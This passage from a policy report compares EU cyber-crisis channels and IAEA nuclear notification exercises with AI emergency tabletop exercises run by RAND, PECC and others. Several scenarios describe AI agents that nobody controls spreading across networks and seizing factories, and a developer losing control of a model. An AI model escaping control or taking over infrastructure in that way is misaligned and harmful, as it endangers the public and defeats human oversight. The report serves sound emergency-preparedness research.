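The published results suggest that these exercises are good at finding missing procedures and introducing people who may later need each other's help. The exercises are less informative about how countries would attribute an attack. Technical teams can establish how an attacker got in, but accusing another state is a political decision. The Blueprint connects this decision to the EU's diplomatic tools but does not set a deadline or explain how governments would agree on a culprit. Cyber Europe 2024 included several types of attacker, but ENISA did not report in its findings whether the participating countries agreed on who was responsible.

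In an AI emergency, responders must also work out whether anyone directed the system at all. OpenAI answered that question five days after Hugging Face announced its breach. An exercise that identifies the attacker after two hours leaves out this period of uncertainty.

Legal limits on sharing are also hard to rehearse. The Blueprint leaves the rules on personal data and classified information in place. For less formal exchanges, responders often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely a recipient may share information. A company could send one government a useful warning under a label that bars that government from passing it to another. Exercises use invented data, so nobody risks a lawsuit by sharing them. Organisers can partly correct for this by having each side's real lawyers approve the release of realistic records and timing how long they take.

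Exercises may also overstate how willing private companies would be to cooperate in a real emergency. Companies that volunteer are probably more cooperative than average, and they lose no real money when an official asks them to shut something down during an exercise. In Singapore, companies were keen to help the police disrupt criminal groups, but a company facing fines and angry customers might be much more cautious. ENISA cannot make companies or governments correct the weaknesses its exercises reveal, so those weaknesses may remain even after a very good exercise.

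### Could these channels carry an AI notification?

The European cyber channels could carry some AI notifications without being changed, because they respond to the effects of an incident. The Blueprint defines an incident as an event that compromises data or digital services, whatever the cause. If an AI agent disrupted ports in two member states, officials could alert the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe before proving that AI was involved. This would avoid the first two hours of delay in the invented port exercise.

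The table applies the existing definitions to five possible AI emergencies.

| Event | Existing channel | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent disrupts ports in two EU countries | CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe | Neither network can order a developer to close an account |
| A faulty model disrupts banks in several G7 countries | Contacts among G7 financial authorities | The developer and countries outside the G7 may hear late |
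| Someone steals a model's weights from a European developer | CSIRTs network, as a breach of confidentiality | The theft may not count as large-scale until someone uses the model |
| A model helps someone towards a biological weapon | IPCR | No computer system has failed, so the cyber networks may not respond |
| An American or Chinese developer loses control of a model | Diplomatic contacts | The Blueprint does not require the developer's government to tell the EU |

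The theft of model weights is a borderline case of a large-scale incident. It clearly compromises confidential data, and the Council asks everyone to share signs of a potential large-scale incident. But an incident only counts as large-scale if it causes disruption or has a significant impact, and a stolen model may do neither for weeks. A duty officer would have to persuade colleagues that a theft with no visible effects needed their attention that night. Gomez and colleagues would escalate it immediately, and the EU could adopt the same rule by adding weight theft to the list of events that must be reported to EU-CyCLONe.

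The biological case could go directly to the political level, since the IPCR covers crises of any kind. Ministers would then lack the assessments that the two cyber networks normally prepare for them. Government AI institutes and health agencies could provide them instead, but someone would first have to assign them the task and tell them whom to contact.

The EU's own institutions have a more basic gap. Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office, while port operators report cyberattacks to national authorities. The Blueprint gives the AI Office no separate role at any of its three levels. The office has a formal link to EU-CyCLONe because it is part of the Commission, which takes part in EU-CyCLONe, but the link needs a rule on who at the AI Office calls whom, and how soon. A drill could test this in one morning by sending the office a developer's report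 of a missing agent and timing how long EU-CyCLONe's duty officers take to hear of it.

The channels also need a backup, because an AI agent could attack the networks that carry the warning. The Council wants member states to prepare for crises in which the internet or telephone lines fail. An AI exercise should therefore cut off the usual channel partway through, without telling participants beforehand.

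Outside Europe, the options are weaker. The Blueprint calls for contact points with NATO and suggests exercises with friendly countries, but many leading AI developers are in the United States and China. The Counter Ransomware Initiative covers more regions, but it is a voluntary forum whose members have no duty to warn each other of an AI emergency. Governments could use its contacts to find the right person in another government. They would still need a separate agreement on how that person must respond.

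## How do countries rehearse together for nuclear accidents?

Unlike the ransomware forum, nuclear safety has a treaty that obliges governments to warn one another of an accident. An office in Vienna receives the warnings at any hour. Governments wrote the treaty because of Chernobyl. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but other countries learned of it two days later, after a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish power station.

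That September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology, adopted two conventions. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. It applies when an accident at a facility or in an activity under a state's control releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could endanger people in another country. The state must immediately report what happened, when and exactly where. It then provides details such as the cause, the weather and radiation measurements as they become available. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

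The duty covers likely releases, so it can begin while the radioactive material is still inside the plant. The two AI laws that Gomez and colleagues examined usually apply only after somebody has been harmed.

The second convention lets a state ask for help, either directly or through the IAEA, but doesn't oblige anyone to send a team. To save time, countries list what they might be able to offer in a database called the Response and Assistance Network, then decide case by case whether to help, as the IAEA explains in its account of a field exercise in Romania.

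### A website, a manual and a severity scale

The IAEA passes on governments' reports and checks rumours with the country concerned. According to its *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014), in 2013 it kept six officers on call for this: a manager, a logistics officer and four technical specialists. They could call in more staff and then work in shifts around the clock.

Governments send their notices through the Unified System for Information Exchange (USIE), a secure website for the contact points of the IAEA's member states. An official can post a notice there once instead of telephoning each country. Governments share radiation measurements on a second platform.

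The *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* explains step by step how to notify other countries and ask for help. It is meant for all countries, including those that haven't joined the conventions. About a quarter of the IAEA's 171 members hadn't joined when it announced the 2019 edition.

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event is. It runs from Level 1 to Level 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Each country rates its own events. Japan first put the accident at Fukushima Daiichi at Level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake. It raised the rating to Level 5 on 18 March and to Level 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April, once it had better estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped. Japan ordered an evacuation without waiting for an accurate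 rating. By the evening of 12 March, a month before the Level 7 rating, it had told everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave.

An AI severity scale would probably have the same problem, so a protocol should not require an agreed rating before the first notice. INES also leaves out deliberate attacks. If an AI scale did the same, it would exclude the hospital attack and much else that governments worry about.

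### Three levels of exercise

Countries rehearse for nuclear accidents in the IAEA's Convention Exercises, or ConvEx. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, says there are ten or more a year. Unlike the Munich pandemic tabletop exercise, they test procedures that states have already agreed on.

The IAEA (2025) describes three levels of ConvEx exercise. ConvEx-1 checks whether contact points answer at any hour, and how quickly. It is the nuclear counterpart of the telephone test in Exercise Crystal.

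ConvEx-2 tests one part of the system at a time. In February 2025, for example, 28 countries spent eight hours practising public communication after an invented accident in Belgium. They published over 90 press statements and 300 posts on a simulated social network, according to the IAEA. A ConvEx-2 can also include fieldwork, as in the Romanian exercise, where teams from eight countries and the IAEA used aircraft and cars to measure radiation.

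The IAEA holds its full exercise, ConvEx-3, every three to five years around a national exercise in one country. The host must assign someone to the preparations for a year, simulate a release that affects other countries, and continue the exercise for at least 24 hours after sending its first message.

Hosts can be hard to find. Before the exercise planned for 2012, the IAEA wrote to China and Korea encouraging them to host. After Morocco volunteered, the IAEA asked countries with nuclear power to reconsider, but none came forward. Morocco became the host, although it has no nuclear power stations, and the IAEA moved the exercise to 2013 because of the Fukushima accident. Governments with reactors may have been busy after the accident, or they may not have wanted to show the world a simulated failure at one of their own plants.

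### Morocco, 2013

The Moroccan exercise lasted 25 hours. Another 58 states took part. Of these, 34 chose the lighter option, mainly confirming messages and practising how to advise their own citizens, while the other 24 also tested parts of their national response. The organisers kept the starting time secret to see how quickly each team started work.

In the scenario, terrorists exploded a bomb containing radioactive caesium in the port of Tangier Med, where about 3,000 people were working or waiting for ferries. Six ships left without permission, bound for six different countries. A second bomb went off in Marrakesh while security forces were searching the city. Together the bombs killed 44 people and injured 465.

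None of this met the threshold for notification under the 1986 convention. Countries exchanged information anyway, as they are expected to under the IAEA's safety standards and the manual. This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests a common manual can help in cases that a treaty's drafters did not have in mind.

The notices worked less well. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded the IAEA's first notice at 08:55, almost two hours after the explosion. The notice did not give the class of emergency, so aviation officials had to assume one. Morocco's communication team had to translate each message and get it approved, and at times it could not keep up. The team also used email and telephone, which helped but made it harder to keep messages secure and traceable. The IAEA also had delays, and some governments' questions went unanswered.

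Europol, the EU's police agency, could spare only one suitable specialist but needed enough to cover three shifts. It also had no cooperation agreement with the IAEA or Morocco, so it could give them only information that was already public. In an AI emergency, the police might well be the first to identify the attackers, and they too could lack the agreements they need to share what they know.

The exercise data also caused trouble. The planners had distributed a forecast in which the radioactive cloud drifted north-east from Tangier. During the exercise, French forecasters posted one in which it drifted north-west from Ceuta instead. According to the aviation agency, Moroccan officials had asked for a change a few days earlier without consulting the other players. Organisers of an AI exercise would face a similar risk with invented server logs, especially if each company prepared its own.

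With few exceptions, neighbouring countries in the exercise did not consult one another about protective measures, such as telling people to stay indoors or banning contaminated food. When the evaluators compared the results with those of the 2005 and 2008 exercises, they found that countries had become better at exchanging information, and international organisations at coordinating what they told the public. But they saw little improvement, if any, on protective measures across the three exercises, which spanned eight years.

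Most participants graded their own performance "satisfactory" or "excellent". These grades don't mean much, because they are self-assessments and only 14 of the 24 states with the more demanding role submitted one.

### Romania, 2025

Later exercises drew more countries. According to the IAEA (2021), 82 states took part when Hungary hosted the exercise in 2017, and 77 when the United Arab Emirates hosted it in 2021. The latest ConvEx-3 ran for 36 hours on 24 and 25 June 2025. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* reports that 76 states and ten international organisations took part.

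The ConvEx-3 exercise simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. According to Indonesia's regulator, BAPETEN, the scenario began with an earthquake. Participants had to decide on evacuations, iodine tablets, and restrictions on food and trade. The IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) describes how teams from seven countries measured radiation from the air and on the ground. The IAEA calls ConvEx-3 a full-scale exercise, but for a country that took part from its own emergency centre, it was closer to a functional one.

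Several features of the Romanian exercise match what the evaluators had asked for after Morocco.

| Recommendation in the 2013 report | What the 2025 exercise included |
|---|---|
| Neighbours should agree on how to consult each other about protective measures | Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures |
| Scenarios should include nuclear security more often | Cyber threats and challenges to the plant's physical protection |
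| The IAEA should look for ways to extend exercises over several days | 36 hours, up from 25 |
| Real journalists should play a more active part | A larger social media simulator; the IAEA does not mention journalists |

The IAEA does not say that the 2013 recommendations led to these features, and the 2021 exercise had already lasted 36 hours. The first row still matters because it concerns the weakness that had persisted through three exercises.

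The IAEA's announcements describe what participants did but give almost no results. The agency promised a final report in time for a conference in Riyadh in December 2025, but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the coordination worked. They don't know whether people on both sides of the Danube would have received the same advice, or how long Romania took to send its first notice.

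Some of the evidence may exist elsewhere. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) was responsible for surveying what governments outside Romania decided and recommended. The NEA says it is now analysing the results with its partners to find gaps. China CDC's *"ConvEx-3 (2025)" International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded* mentions areas for improvement that China identified in its own evaluation.

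### Which changes can be traced?

The clearest change in the system came from a real accident, Fukushima. Governments wanted to know what might happen next, but the IAEA's main job was to pass on information that Japan had confirmed. In September 2011, the agency's members endorsed an action plan that also made it responsible for analysing emergencies and describing how they might develop.

Morocco's exercise was the first active test of this new role. The IAEA produced assessments, but some went out late because data were missing or the internal approval process was slow. Its evaluators concluded that the process needed strengthening. The IAEA now lists assessment and prognosis among the things ConvEx-2 exercises test.

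Changes to the manual are harder to trace. An IAEA officer said that the 2019 edition included changes "due to the lessons identified in exchanging information during incidents, emergencies and exercises", but this statement does not connect any particular exercise to a particular change. After the Moroccan exercise, Spain asked for templates on USIE for responding to requests for assistance, and the 2019 manual added similar forms. Spain's request may have led to these forms, but they came six years later, and no available document links the two.

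Lessons from one exercise may also have shaped a later one. In 2013 the evaluators noted that no full exercise with many countries had yet tested the assistance process. According to the IAEA, the 2021 exercise was the first to include an IAEA assistance mission, with experts from France, South Korea and elsewhere.

### Without fallout to measure

The nuclear system works partly because governments gain little by hiding a large release of radiation. They can expect their neighbours' detectors to find it within days, as Sweden's did in 1986. But if someone stole an AI model's weights, no instrument abroad would detect the theft, and the developer's government could say nothing for months. An AI version of the notification convention would therefore rely much more on governments' honesty, unless states also agreed on a way to check developers' records.

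Countries also measure radiation in agreed units, so their officials can compare readings and use international guidance to decide whether to evacuate a town or ban its milk. Nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI system that has escaped control. Governments could count the copies known to be running or the hospitals affected, and set a limit for each. These figures would be cruder than a radiation reading, and the number of copies would have to come largely from companies.

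In nuclear planning, the "accident state" is the country responsible for the facility or activity involved. It sends the notice and, in a ConvEx-3, also hosts the exercise. But the hospital attack involved four countries, and each government could reasonably argue that another should send the notice. An AI protocol should require any government that learns of the emergency to send one, even if this produces four notices about the same event. Organisers could test this rule by giving two governments the same evidence and seeing whether each assumes the other has reported it.

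A treaty on AI emergencies may have to wait for a disaster, as the nuclear treaty did. Governments could agree on a manual more easily, but they might pay less attention to it without a treaty behind it, which the nuclear manual has always had. An AI version of ConvEx-1 would need only a list of contact points and someone to call them. For an AI version of ConvEx-2, governments could rehearse one difficult task, such as passing a developer's records from one country to another within an hour.

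A full exercise would need a host country. The most useful hosts would be the countries with the leading AI developers, since their officials and companies would have the most to do in a real emergency. But those countries might be no more willing to volunteer than the countries with reactors were in 2011.

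## What AI exercises have been held, and what did they find?

No country appears to have hosted an AI exercise on the scale of ConvEx-3. Most AI exercises with published results are tabletop exercises that last a few hours, and in most of them the participants play the leaders of one government. Such an exercise can show what those leaders would want from other countries in an AI emergency, but not whether those countries would provide it.

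### Three European cabinets

RAND Europe ran the same scenario with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers during a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

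The attackers were criminals using FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. In the first turn, ministers had some influence because they could put pressure on the developer. In the second, an equally capable open-weight rival with few safety restrictions appeared, so limiting access to FlowGPT would achieve much less. Participants therefore had to notice which of their measures depended on a developer's cooperation.

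Participating officials disagreed about whether they were facing a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and nobody had agreed in advance how many attacks, or how rapid an increase, would make them a national emergency. The officials spent time debating this instead of responding.

The decisions were harder because the government had promoted FlowGPT and considered its developer a strategic asset. To act against the model, the government would have to admit that it had failed to govern it, and damage the company. The government also had no reliable way to assess the model independently, so ministers would have to decide whether to restrict the company based largely on the company's own risk assessments, which might be biased.

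For other countries, the most important result may be that the government with the most power over a developer can also have the strongest reasons to play down an incident. This is another argument for letting any affected country raise the alarm without waiting for the developer's home government. RAND Europe wrote this conflict of interest into the scenario, so the exercises cannot show how common it would be. But it became one of the main subjects of discussion, even though the company and the money were imaginary.

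Participants also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with small groups of trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. Each session simulated only one cabinet, so no foreign government could refuse the information, leak it or ask for more. The exercises therefore did not test an agreed procedure between states.

Most of the priorities that participants named correspond to points at which they had got stuck.

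| Difficulty during the exercise | What participants wanted beforehand |
|---|---|
| They debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis | Agreed escalation thresholds |
| They did not know how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first | Systematic reviews of cyberdefences |
| They relied on the developer's account of its model's risks | The technical capacity to assess models independently |
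| The developer chose what to tell them | Structured information flows, with public funding and procurement as leverage |
| Broad warnings and silence both seemed unhelpful | Specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk |
| International negotiations were too slow | Multilateral arrangements that can start quickly |

A government that buys a developer's services could use the contract to require the developer to hand over records, without waiting for a new law. But a country attacked through a foreign model may have no contract with the model's developer, and would then need governments that do to pass the records on.

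### The American exercises

According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations in the United States for policymakers, companies, academics and international partners. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), published in October 2025, was the first of the centre's after-action reports.

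In the usual format, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without having to prepare. They often play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and an expert briefs the group on events set 12 to 18 months in the future. The participants discuss options from their imaginary staff, then agree on advice for the president. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again.

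Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises and specific incidents. They use the exercises to learn what information officials would look for, what capabilities they would lack and which plans they would want to have ready. Girven, who works on the series, says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

### Robot Insurgency: the response depends on the culprit

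RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, for unknown reasons.

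The responses that participants favoured for each possible culprit conflicted most clearly over China. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants thought they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking for this help.

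A wrong guess could therefore do more damage than a delay. The same agents might also be attacking China, which could see an American mobilisation as preparation for war.

Participants identified some actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A coordination protocol could begin with similar measures, because states can take them before agreeing on a culprit. States should tell one another what they are doing, since a sudden change in one state's military communications may look threatening to the others.

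Not knowing whether more attacks would follow made it harder for participants to stay cautious and led them to favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. An early notice from another country listing the systems under attack there might help responders decide which systems to protect next.

All four groups concluded that they would need international cooperation, including with China, against a rogue agent. They wanted a back channel to China on this subject in place before an emergency, because it would be difficult to set one up in the time available during one. The groups only played American officials, so their conclusions don't show whether China would respond.

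Some of the proposed responses would affect other countries. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. If the data centre were abroad, even isolating it would need the host government's help or consent.

Participants also doubted that the government could shut down only the most dangerous machines. They did not know which machines were vulnerable, and would need help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were foreign. In two of the runs, participants discussed what to ask the public to do. Some wanted citizens to act as a kind of civil defence force and perhaps destroy machines that posed a risk. Others objected that people might smash equipment needed to end the crisis. The groups agreed only that they would need a clear public message.

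### Who gave these answers?

The four runs had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the other 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely. All 11 people in the last run had government experience, while the third run had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. All four groups wanted faster attribution and a channel to China, and because the groups were so different, this result is somewhat less likely to reflect the habits of one profession.

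RAND first looked for officials whose offices worked closely on AI policy, then widened the search to other agencies with national security responsibilities. It deliberately included people without a technical background, but the participants may still have known more about AI than the ministers who would handle a real emergency. A real emergency may therefore involve more confusion than the exercises showed.

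The scenario also makes attribution easier. Participants have to act under uncertainty in the first turn, but in the second the organisers tell them who is responsible, so they never have to establish the cause themselves or persuade a sceptical ally that the evidence is good enough. The exercises therefore show how much attribution matters without testing how governments would achieve it.

The first four runs showed that people wanted rapid attribution, but not whether it would be useful. Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with groups that had rapid attribution, better protection for infrastructure or a ready-made response plan to criticise. This would be closer to an experiment. If groups with rapid attribution made markedly different decisions, that would be some evidence that it was useful.

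### When the emergency has no clear beginning

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes an emergency that is harder to recognise than a robot attack. In the scenario, which RAND ran seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploits Americans' worries about AI safety and job losses through a coordinated information campaign, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers again played the president's senior advisers.

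The players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. Genuine protests, foreign propaganda, computer intrusions and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. State and local officials might face the campaign first, with no clear communication with federal agencies and little understanding of the systems involved. An international protocol could fail in the same way if the first warning reached a local police force that had never heard of the national contact point.

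Players thought that the United States and its allies would respond better if they attributed such campaigns jointly, but found that these governments lacked the mechanisms to do so. The allies themselves did not take part, and the games did not test an agreed procedure between states.

The players also concluded that the propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. This is plausible, but the public in the scenario was imaginary, so the games are not evidence of how real people would react.

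### Other RAND scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated, causing a global pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. One of the main questions was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people trying to misuse them. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

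This priority suggests that some AI emergencies should go through existing health channels, since doctors would see the patients before anyone knew that AI was involved. WHO would then need a way to reach AI specialists quickly.

Another 26 games took place between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* deals mostly with job losses, tax revenue and the power of AI companies, which are largely outside the work of an emergency contact point. But its recommendations include independent government evaluation of advanced models and plans for dealing with dominant AI companies, ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention. The European officials had similar concerns about relying on FlowGPT's developer.

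The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that, unlike these scenarios, began with a warning that might be false. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer, followed by signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible discovery of AGI. Opening with an uncertain warning is useful in a joint exercise because governments would have to decide whether to warn others about something that might not have happened.

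### Forty people in Dalian

The clearest published example of an exercise with participants from different countries took place in Dalian, China, on 24 August 2026. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a network of officials, business people and researchers, held it alongside a meeting of senior officials from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include China and the United States. The non-profit AI Safety Asia facilitated the exercise.

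About 40 people from governments, businesses, universities and think tanks in a dozen economies took part in the exercise, according to Luo and Miailhe's PECC account (2026). The scenario was an AI-related disruption to shipping and trade in the region, and the central question was whether participants knew whom to call.

The organisers avoided current regional disputes, did not identify an AI provider and required no technical expertise. These choices probably made it easier for people from different governments to join, but they also left out some of the hardest questions in a real emergency, such as which country's company was involved and who could see its records.

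Participants worked in two taskforces over three rounds. In every round, each person separately recorded how worried they were, how serious they thought the economic impact was and how well they understood the cause. Individual records like these can reveal doubts that people don't raise in a group discussion.

Participants' worry and their estimates of the economic damage rose sharply from the second round onwards, but most of them understood the cause poorly until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that an arrangement that starts only after someone confirms the cause will start too late. This supports the provisional notice proposed for the invented port emergency. But the evidence is limited because the organisers controlled when the clues appeared. Luo and Miailhe also give no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the gap between worry and understanding was.

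They report that participants lacked an accepted way to recognise and classify AI incidents, and that this was a bigger obstacle than a lack of information. The European officials, by contrast, wanted much more information from the developer. This may be because FlowGPT had a known developer that could withhold evidence, while in Dalian there was no identified provider to ask. A protocol needs to cover both problems, because a government that has a shared classification to help it decide whether to call its neighbours still needs a way to obtain server logs.

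The Dalian disruption arose from interactions between AI systems that each optimized for efficiency, an unusual cause for an emergency exercise. There was no attacker, and every system did what its operator intended. Luo and Miailhe list this among their findings, although it was presumably written into the scenario. It still exposes a weakness in any rule that requires operators to report only faults, since every operator could truthfully say that its own system was working normally.

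Cooperation across borders was improvised and late because participants had no agreed channel for it. Both taskforces asked for one that would connect technical specialists with trade officials. They also wanted clear responsibility for decisions, human involvement in those decisions, and a plan for using AI in trade that included arrangements for incidents. They cited the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, as a precedent.

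PECC used the results in its written contribution to an APEC policy discussion the next day. Its executive director also briefed the senior officials, who were preparing a document on AI and the digital economy for their leaders, so the findings reached governments quickly. The exercise did not test an agreed procedure between states, and its main conclusion was that the participants lacked one.

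### Two meetings in Geneva

AI Safety Asia also held a tabletop exercise with Chatham House in Geneva in July 2026. No detailed public account of the scenario, participants or results appears to be available, so it adds little evidence about how governments would respond.

AI Safety Asia, which facilitated the Dalian exercise, had already described coordination between governments as limited or absent in a proposal made before the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It proposed a 55-minute ministerial session on "AI crisis diplomacy", with speeches and discussion rather than an exercise, followed by private calls and a confidential memo. The Dalian findings thus confirmed what the facilitator already believed. That belief may well be correct, but an exercise designed and evaluated by an independent team would provide stronger evidence.

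On 6 May 2026, during Geneva Cyber Week, the United Nations International Computing Centre held an exercise called "Black Box Decisions". According to UNICC (2026), cybersecurity and technology staff from UN bodies and other international organisations took part. They faced disrupted services, misinformation, legal problems and damage to their reputation, while malicious activity became harder to distinguish from normal use. Technical and leadership groups proposed responses and had to defend them under pressure.

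This division into groups could work well in an AI exercise between states. An engineer might want to keep a compromised system running to learn more about an attacker, while a leader might want to shut it down before the public finds out. If they sit in separate groups, someone in one group has to explain the choice clearly enough for the other to act on it.

UNICC's announcement shows that international organisations are practising for AI-related crises, but it describes only the topics of the final discussion and gives no detailed findings, so it is unclear how well they do it. The exercise concerned decisions within organisations, and there is no sign that it tested an agreed procedure between states. UNICC has run more than 40 tabletop exercises over two years and trained over 1,000 people, so it could probably repeat this one with governments if they asked.

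Military AI raises further problems because some incident rules exclude it. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), includes a chapter on a tabletop exercise about buying and using military AI and responding to incidents. Including procurement is sensible because a contract signed years before an emergency may determine whether the armed forces can inspect a system themselves or have to ask its supplier.

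### What a short discussion can establish

A small, inexpensive tabletop exercise can reveal a missing procedure. If 15 senior officials can't say what would make a cyberattack a national crisis, their government has a problem, even if the invented attack is unrealistic. Repeating the exercise with other groups may also show which questions almost always come up. In RAND's exercises, one such question was who had caused the attack.

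But such exercises can't show how common a problem is, or how likely a government is to choose a particular response, because they have few participants and the organisers choose them. In the American series, RAND also wrote the options that the imaginary staff presented. A group that sees three military options and one diplomatic option may discuss force more than it otherwise would. Organisers could test this by giving similar groups different sets of options.

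Participants in these exercises asked for better attribution, backup infrastructure, independent experts and new international channels. These requests need particular caution because participants did not have to pay for any of them or say what they would give up. Organisers could learn more by giving the group a budget that covers only two of the four. The choice would show what participants value, but not whether the measures work.

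Agreement between exercises is also weaker evidence when they share a design. The European and American exercises both used RAND's "Day After" method, with a crisis over two turns and discussion among leaders, so they could easily share its blind spots. Their agreement with the Dalian exercise is stronger evidence because that exercise had different organisers, a different scenario and individual records, although its organisers started with an interest in closer cooperation.

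An exercise also needs a clear aim. Brian Donohue, a security researcher quoted by Hurley, warns that without one, people end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, suggests that technical teams practise their documented procedures and note whatever they have to improvise. States would first need to write such procedures for AI emergencies. Without them, participants have to improvise everything, as they did in Dalian, and evaluators cannot tell whether a procedure was bad or participants failed to follow a good one.

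### The G7's planned exercises

The G7's finance authorities may be able to go further because they already have procedures to test. On 15 October 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks* quotes a Japanese official as saying that the results would help the authorities test existing protocols and revise their manuals. Private financial institutions could take part in some exercises.

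LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, quotes a person familiar with the talks who compared the planned G7 bank exercises to emergency training in a flight simulator. Possible scenarios include a cyberattack strengthened by AI and an attack on AI infrastructure itself. The second could cut banks off from a service they depend on even if nobody had broken into their own systems.

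One reason for the plan is that companies have less time to fix vulnerabilities. LB.ua reports that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, attackers exploited a vulnerability no later than the day it became public. The figure was 20 percentage points lower in 2025 and about 20% in 2018. A bank that waits for a public warning will therefore often be too late. Financial authorities would have to share information about unfixed vulnerabilities, which is the information they have most reason to keep secret. An exercise could test whether they would share it.

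As of early December 2026, the G7 doesn't appear to have held the first of these exercises. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported on 17 October that officials had not announced a date, and there seem to be no later reports of an exercise.

The G7 completed an ordinary cyber exercise, not an AI exercise, on 18 May 2026. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, it simulated a large attack across all G7 countries and brought together finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities. It is a useful starting point for the AI exercises.

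It's also unclear which protocols the AI exercises would test. The Japanese official referred to existing protocols, while LB.ua describes the governments' own contingency plans. If every authority follows only its national plan, the exercise could reveal conflicts between those plans, but it would not necessarily test an agreement on who warns whom and how soon. The G7 could clarify what will be tested by publishing the objectives before the first exercise, even if it kept the scenario secret.

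The announcements mention private financial institutions as possible participants, but not AI developers. Without a developer taking part, the authorities could practise what banks should do when a model fails or an attack spreads, but they couldn't test how quickly the developer would explain the problem, restrict access or provide a safe version.

G7 governments have been less willing to agree on sharing information about AI incidents in general. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report, describes a French proposal for a high-level group to test advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents. France's digital minister sought commitments at two ministerial meetings in September and October. The United States was not ready to join the other six countries in a statement and asked to wait for its own assessment.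 A White House official called the proposal vague and raised concerns about bureaucracy.

Technology ministers met virtually on 20 October, five days after the finance ministers' agreement. France then published its own summary and planned to return to the talks in December. The G7 has agreed to rehearse AI attacks on banks but has no general arrangement for members to tell one another about AI incidents. The finance authorities probably had an easier task, since they already worked together on cyberattacks and could add AI to the scenario.

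### What developers rehearse by themselves

AI developers hold internal exercises too, but very little about them is public. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, electricity or water. Much of the planning concerns the political reaction, especially how to educate members of Congress.

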